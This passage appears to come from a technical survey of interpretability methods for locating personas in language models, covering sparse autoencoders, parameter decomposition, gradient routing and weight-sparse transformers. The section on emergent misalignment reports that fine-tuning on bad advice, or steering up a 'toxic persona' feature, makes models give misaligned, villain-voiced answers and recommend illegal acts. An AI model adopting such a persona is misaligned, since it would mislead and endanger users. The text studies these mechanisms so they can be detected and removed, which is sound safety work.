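Every search so far looked for heads, neurons or weights, which the architecture defines before training begins. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that these units often don't match the computations a network has learned. In the small language model they studied, one attention behaviour, such as looking back at the previous token, involves several heads. A persona could likewise look spread across thousands of neurons but be simple when described in other units. Researchers have tried to learn better units from a model's activations and from its weights. They have also trained new models that keep a behaviour in a known place from the start.

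### What a sparse autoencoder does

A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation vector $h$ as a sum of learned directions, and for any one token it uses only a few of them. In its simplest form, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_k |z_k|,\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_k z_k d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, $z_k\ge 0$ is how active the feature is, and $b$ is a constant vector. The first term penalises an inaccurate copy of $h$, and the second penalises the use of many features. A version called TopK drops the second term and keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. The autoencoder usually has far more features than $h$ has entries, so it can give separate features to signals that share neurons through superposition.

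In the earlier example of a layer with two neurons and three features, text about arithmetic gives the activations (−0.5, −0.87), which involve both neurons but only one learned feature. Projecting out the sycophancy direction weakened arithmetic by a quarter, because the two directions overlap. Subtracting the sycophancy feature's contribution, $z_k d_k$, would not change the activations on arithmetic text, because $z_k$ is zero there. Real autoencoders don't separate features this cleanly.

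### The toxic persona feature

The best-known persona feature comes from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a TopK autoencoder with 2.1 million features, 64 of them active per token, on the middle layer of the base model, using ordinary pre-training text. They then fine-tuned the chat model on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and looked for features that had become more active.

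The researchers began the search by measuring how much each feature's average activity rose on 44 prompts that can bring out misalignment, and kept about 1,000 of the features with the largest rises. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these at the same strength and kept the 40 that caused the most misalignment. Finally, they found the highest strength for each of the 40 at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and compared the features at those strengths, which left ten.

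The strongest was feature 10, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona feature. It is numbered 10 because it had the tenth-largest rise. It is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training text, and on jailbreaks that assign a persona in chats. Its activity separated persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

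Steering the original GPT-4o up along this feature produced misaligned answers in the voice of a comic villain. Steering the fine-tuned models down along it suppressed their misalignment. The researchers chose the features using the same 44 prompts they used to measure these effects, which probably exaggerates the effects somewhat, but steering also changed behaviour on a broader set of prompts. The result isn't specific to GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated this kind of comparison in four open-weight models. Steering a single feature made as many as 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and it brought misaligned models back almost to their original rates.

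So one learned feature can be an installing set, at least under a lenient definition of the persona. The toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not state more falsehoods, whereas a feature for sarcasm and satire did increase falsehoods. No single feature matched any fine-tuned model's pattern of bad behaviour, so reproducing a fine-tuned persona in full may take several features.

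The downward steering doesn't show that the fine-tuned models depend on feature 10. Subtracting a fixed vector, like zeroing a neuron, can push activations past the values they had before fine-tuning. The ten directions also overlap more than random ones do, so subtracting one may affect the others. A better test would hold feature 10 at its value before fine-tuning without altering the other nine. *BLOCK-EM* restrained 20 such features during training, but misalignment eventually returned through other features.

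### Hundreds of features for one character

Steering with one feature does not identify all the features a persona normally uses. *Persona Subgraphs* (Murugan) lists these features for eight personas in Gemma-2-2B, using attribution graphs, which estimate how features influence one another and the output. Each persona had between 620 and 1,369 signature features, most of them in layers 21 to 24. Amplifying them changed the model's output to fit the persona.

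The average overlap between personas was 21.3%, measured as the number of features two personas share divided by the number that either uses. At that overlap, if two personas had equally many features, each would share about 35% of its features with the other. Cintas and colleagues found much more sharing among raw activations for ethical views, but the models and methods differ too much for a direct comparison.

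These lists are not minimal sets. A group of 1,000 features can change the output when amplified together even if 900 of them contribute nothing. The features are concentrated in late layers, but the personas may arise elsewhere. An experimenter could rank the signature features by their individual effects and amplify only the top 1, 10 and 100 in turn, keeping the total amplification constant.

Other researchers compared the default assistant with role-played characters and characters in stories in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma chat model. They discarded features that were rare, appeared everywhere or had no clear effect when steered, which left 108, 225 and 196 features at three layers. The assistant shared 30, 44 and 24 of these with role-played characters, but only 1, 7 and 4 with characters in stories. The model therefore seems to represent a role-played character by adding to the assistant's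 features, and a character in a story mostly without them.

One feature at layer 9 was active in about 4% of ordinary assistant answers, but in nearly all stories and answers from three of the four role-played characters. When this feature was steered down, the model playing an elven archivist kept her name and job but talked like the assistant. A single feature can evidently control how fully a model plays a part, but not which part. An experimenter who scores only style might therefore count the persona as removed, even though the model would still give the archivist's name if asked who it was.

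### Few features, many weights

A small set of features can involve many parameters. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) point out in *Weights Read and Write Features* that finding a feature doesn't reveal which weights create or use it. As with any other persona direction, deleting the feature from the weights would mean editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream before the layer where the feature was found.

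Supplying the edit from outside takes few numbers. Subtracting the feature only where it is active is the same as adding one neuron to the network:

$$h\leftarrow h-\max(0,\;e_k\cdot h+c_k)\,d_k$$

where $e_k$ and $c_k$ are the weights with which the autoencoder detects the feature. In Llama-3.1-8B this neuron would have 8,193 numbers, fewer than a rank-one adapter on one of the model's MLP matrices. The formula is exact only if the feature's activity depends on its own reading alone. With TopK, a feature also has to beat its competitors.

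Finding those numbers takes far more resources than storing them. Training the GPT-4o autoencoder took 136 billion tokens. If the goal is only a steering vector, prompting for the persona and averaging the activations takes far less computation. But the autoencoder can reveal a persona nobody thought to prompt for. When Wang and colleagues ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without any test for misalignment, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

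### Different seeds, different features

The number of features in a persona also depends on the autoencoder. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In autoencoders with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared across seeds. The features of TopK autoencoders, the type used for GPT-4o, varied more with the seed than those of autoencoders trained with the penalty above.

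The features that change between seeds seem to matter less. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. Unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns. The toxic persona feature has a large effect, so it is probably stable, but confirming this would require a second autoencoder on GPT-4o. Murugan's lists of hundreds of features are more likely to include some that another seed would replace.

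Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features often cover the same small region of activation space, which autoencoders trained from different seeds divide differently. For example, one autoencoder might learn the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). A persona along (1, 0) then needs one feature from the first autoencoder and two from the second, although the model hasn't changed. An experimenter could avoid this dependence on the seed by reporting the number of independent directions that the features span.

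### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Parameter decomposition looks for units in the weights themselves. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts, each with the same form as a rank-one adapter:

$$W\approx\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each part reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method (SPD) can separate computations in superposition. A matrix can be split into such parts in infinitely many ways, so SPD looks for a split in which each input needs only a few of them.

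For each part, a very small network predicts an importance $g_c(x)$ between 0 and 1 on input $x$. Training then multiplies the part by

$$m_c=g_c(x)+\big(1-g_c(x)\big)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A part with importance 1 stays whole, and a part with importance 0 shrinks by a random amount. The full loss has four terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}+\beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}}+\beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}}+\beta_3\sum_c |g_c(x)|^p$$

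The first term penalises any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights. The second penalises changes in the model's output when all its parts are masked at random, and the third does the same with only one layer masked at a time. The last term pushes every importance towards zero, so a part keeps a high importance only if masking it would change the output.

SPD shrinks unimportant parts together, which helps it detect "either" pairs, where either part can do the job alone. Searches that remove one component at a time miss these pairs. SPD can't rate both parts at zero without sometimes damaging the output. But with random masks, two parts both fall below a tenth of their strength in only one of every hundred draws, and ten backups almost never all fall that low together. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore developed a successor, VPD, which replaces the random masks with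 ones chosen to do as much damage as possible.

A decomposition of this kind would also make it easier to go from single inputs to a whole persona. An experimenter could collect every part that is important on at least one of a hundred test prompts. The remaining parts are unimportant on all hundred, so deleting them all at once should hardly change the answers. The collection would also include the parts for grammar and facts. To isolate the persona, the experimenter would compare collections from prompts with and without the persona, then test the parts that differ.

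### How far decomposition has got

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested SPD only on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) then applied it to GPT-2 small. Removing at most two rank-one parts made the model less likely to connect Tiger Woods with golf and left its outputs on unrelated examples largely unchanged. Counted in rank-one parts, this is close to the smallest possible edit to existing weights, but it affected one fact rather than a disposition that shows in every answer.

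The largest language model that researchers have decomposed as a whole is the four-layer, 67-million-parameter model in the VPD study. Bushnaq and colleagues used the resulting parts to explain how the model chooses "his" or "her" and how it closes brackets. They also edited by hand the part of its computation that predicts emotions, which is the closest anyone has come to a persona with this method.

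Cao and colleagues applied their method to Qwen-3-8B, but decomposed only one attention matrix, in layer 17. They tie each part to an activation feature and train the parts to reproduce that matrix's output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the network. They also compared methods on one MLP matrix of Gemma-2-2B. A judge model was given four texts on which a part was active and one from another part, and had to pick the odd one out. It was right 62% of the time with their method and 20% with VPD, the same as guessing. VPD's developers might have tuned it better, but the result suggests that VPD can't yet be run on a larger model without changes.

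None of these studies tests a persona. Cao and colleagues suggest, as future work, decomposing the changes that fine-tuning makes. That would be the most useful next step for the persona question because it could show whether harmful fine-tuning adds new parts or mainly strengthens existing ones.

The attention results from VPD are also relevant to the claim about three heads. If one part writes the persona signal through many heads in a layer, the three highest-scoring heads could be the ones that write the largest shares of it. Removing that part would be a single edit but could change weights in all 28 heads. Like a rank-one adapter, the part is small only in that it takes few numbers to describe.

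### Gradient routing

Instead of searching a finished model, developers can decide where a behaviour will go before they train it. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by masking gradients, the signals that tell each weight how to change. For an ordinary network, the gradient at a unit $v$ is a sum over the units $u$ that it feeds. Gradient routing multiplies each term by a number $\alpha$ that depends on the training example:

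$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_u \alpha_{(v,u)}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

When every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. When an $\alpha$ is 0, the network learns nothing from the example through that connection. The network computes its output as usual, so the masks affect only what each region learns.

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model so that it learned to predict the word "California" only through the first entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, that entry was also linked to words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had applied this restriction only to "California". Adding a value to this one entry made the model write about California, whereas a steering vector changes thousands of numbers.

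The researchers call the spread to related words absorption. Once a region has learned something useful, the network uses it for similar text and is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere. Absorption would matter for personas because nobody can label every flattering sentence in a training corpus. In a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, the researchers routed stories about forests to extra neurons and then deleted those neurons. This worked better than filtering when only some of the forest stories were labelled. But the model also became worse at the stories it was supposed to keep, and routing more data made this worse.

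That drawback is larger in a 0.7-billion-parameter model. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words about virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers, then deleted those 640 neurons. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary text to repair it, and on two virology examples to test whether the knowledge returned easily. The table shows the increase in loss, a measure of prediction error, at each stage.

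| Text | After deleting the neurons | After the further training |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | 1.687 | 0.182 |
| Virology, without the 20 routed words | 1.638 | 0.171 |
| Ordinary web text | 1.939 | 0.032 |

Deleting the 640 neurons at first harmed the model's performance on ordinary text more than on virology, so the model also relied on them for much else. The effect became specific to virology only after extra training to repair the model. Without that training, the neurons would not count as a removal set.

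Later versions address this problem by also training the model with the region switched off. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), examples of unwanted knowledge update only the weights set aside for it, and the model processes all other examples with those weights set to zero. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts the idea to existing mixture-of-experts models. The method freezes the shared weights, lets hazardous text update only certain experts, and blocks those experts on ordinary text. Developers could then remove those experts without ever retraining the whole model.

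These studies route words, topics and hazardous knowledge, not personas. In the closest case, a toy agent on a five-by-five grid learned to go to diamonds with one module and to ghosts with another. Using only the diamond module steered it away from ghosts, even when the training signal had identified the diamond and ghost squares in as few as 1% of episodes.

A persona would be harder to route than a word like "California", since no single token carries it. Developers would have to label whole passages, and a villain's speech also contains grammar, plot and facts that the rest of the model should learn. They would also have to start routing early, since OLMo-3-7B had usable persona vectors almost from the beginning of pretraining. Moving a persona within a finished model, as the mixture-of-experts method does with knowledge, avoids the need to start early, but the shared weights would stay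 frozen and might still produce the persona on their own.

### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) constrain the whole network instead of one behaviour. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, and each neuron has just a few connections. They also keep about three quarters of the activations at zero.

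They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end in a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they learned a mask that selected which of the network's nodes to keep, and froze the others at their average values. A node here is a neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one point where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from an ordinary model that predicts text equally well.

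The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. Two neurons in the first MLP detect the quotation mark and its type. An attention head in layer 10 then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. Across the tasks, keeping only the circuit preserved performance, and deleting only the circuit severely damaged performance.

With 12 nodes, an experimenter would have only 4,096 subsets to test for a smaller working circuit. Gao and colleagues report that their pruning often leaves removable nodes, some of which they took out by hand, so the published circuit sizes aren't proven minimums. For another task, counting nested brackets, their explanation uses six channels but leaves out 11 more attention channels and 48 neurons that were part of the circuit.

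*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in such models have an understandable role, far more than in an ordinary model. If this held for a weight-sparse model with personas, researchers could search for the individual weights behind one. In an ordinary model, a single weight usually takes part in too many computations for that.

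Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability, both to train and to run. They haven't yet scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable. They didn't test a persona, and models trained only on Python would have little character to study.

The researchers also tried to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one. They trained small maps, called bridges, to translate activations between the two models at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other kind. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well.

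Gao and colleagues propose training bridged models on narrow but important behaviours such as deception and refusal. The same design would suit sycophancy, with flattering and frank answers as the training text. However, the small circuit would be in the sparse model. The bridge passes changes to the ordinary model as vectors added to its activations, so even a successful test would produce another steering vector rather than a short list of the ordinary model's weights.
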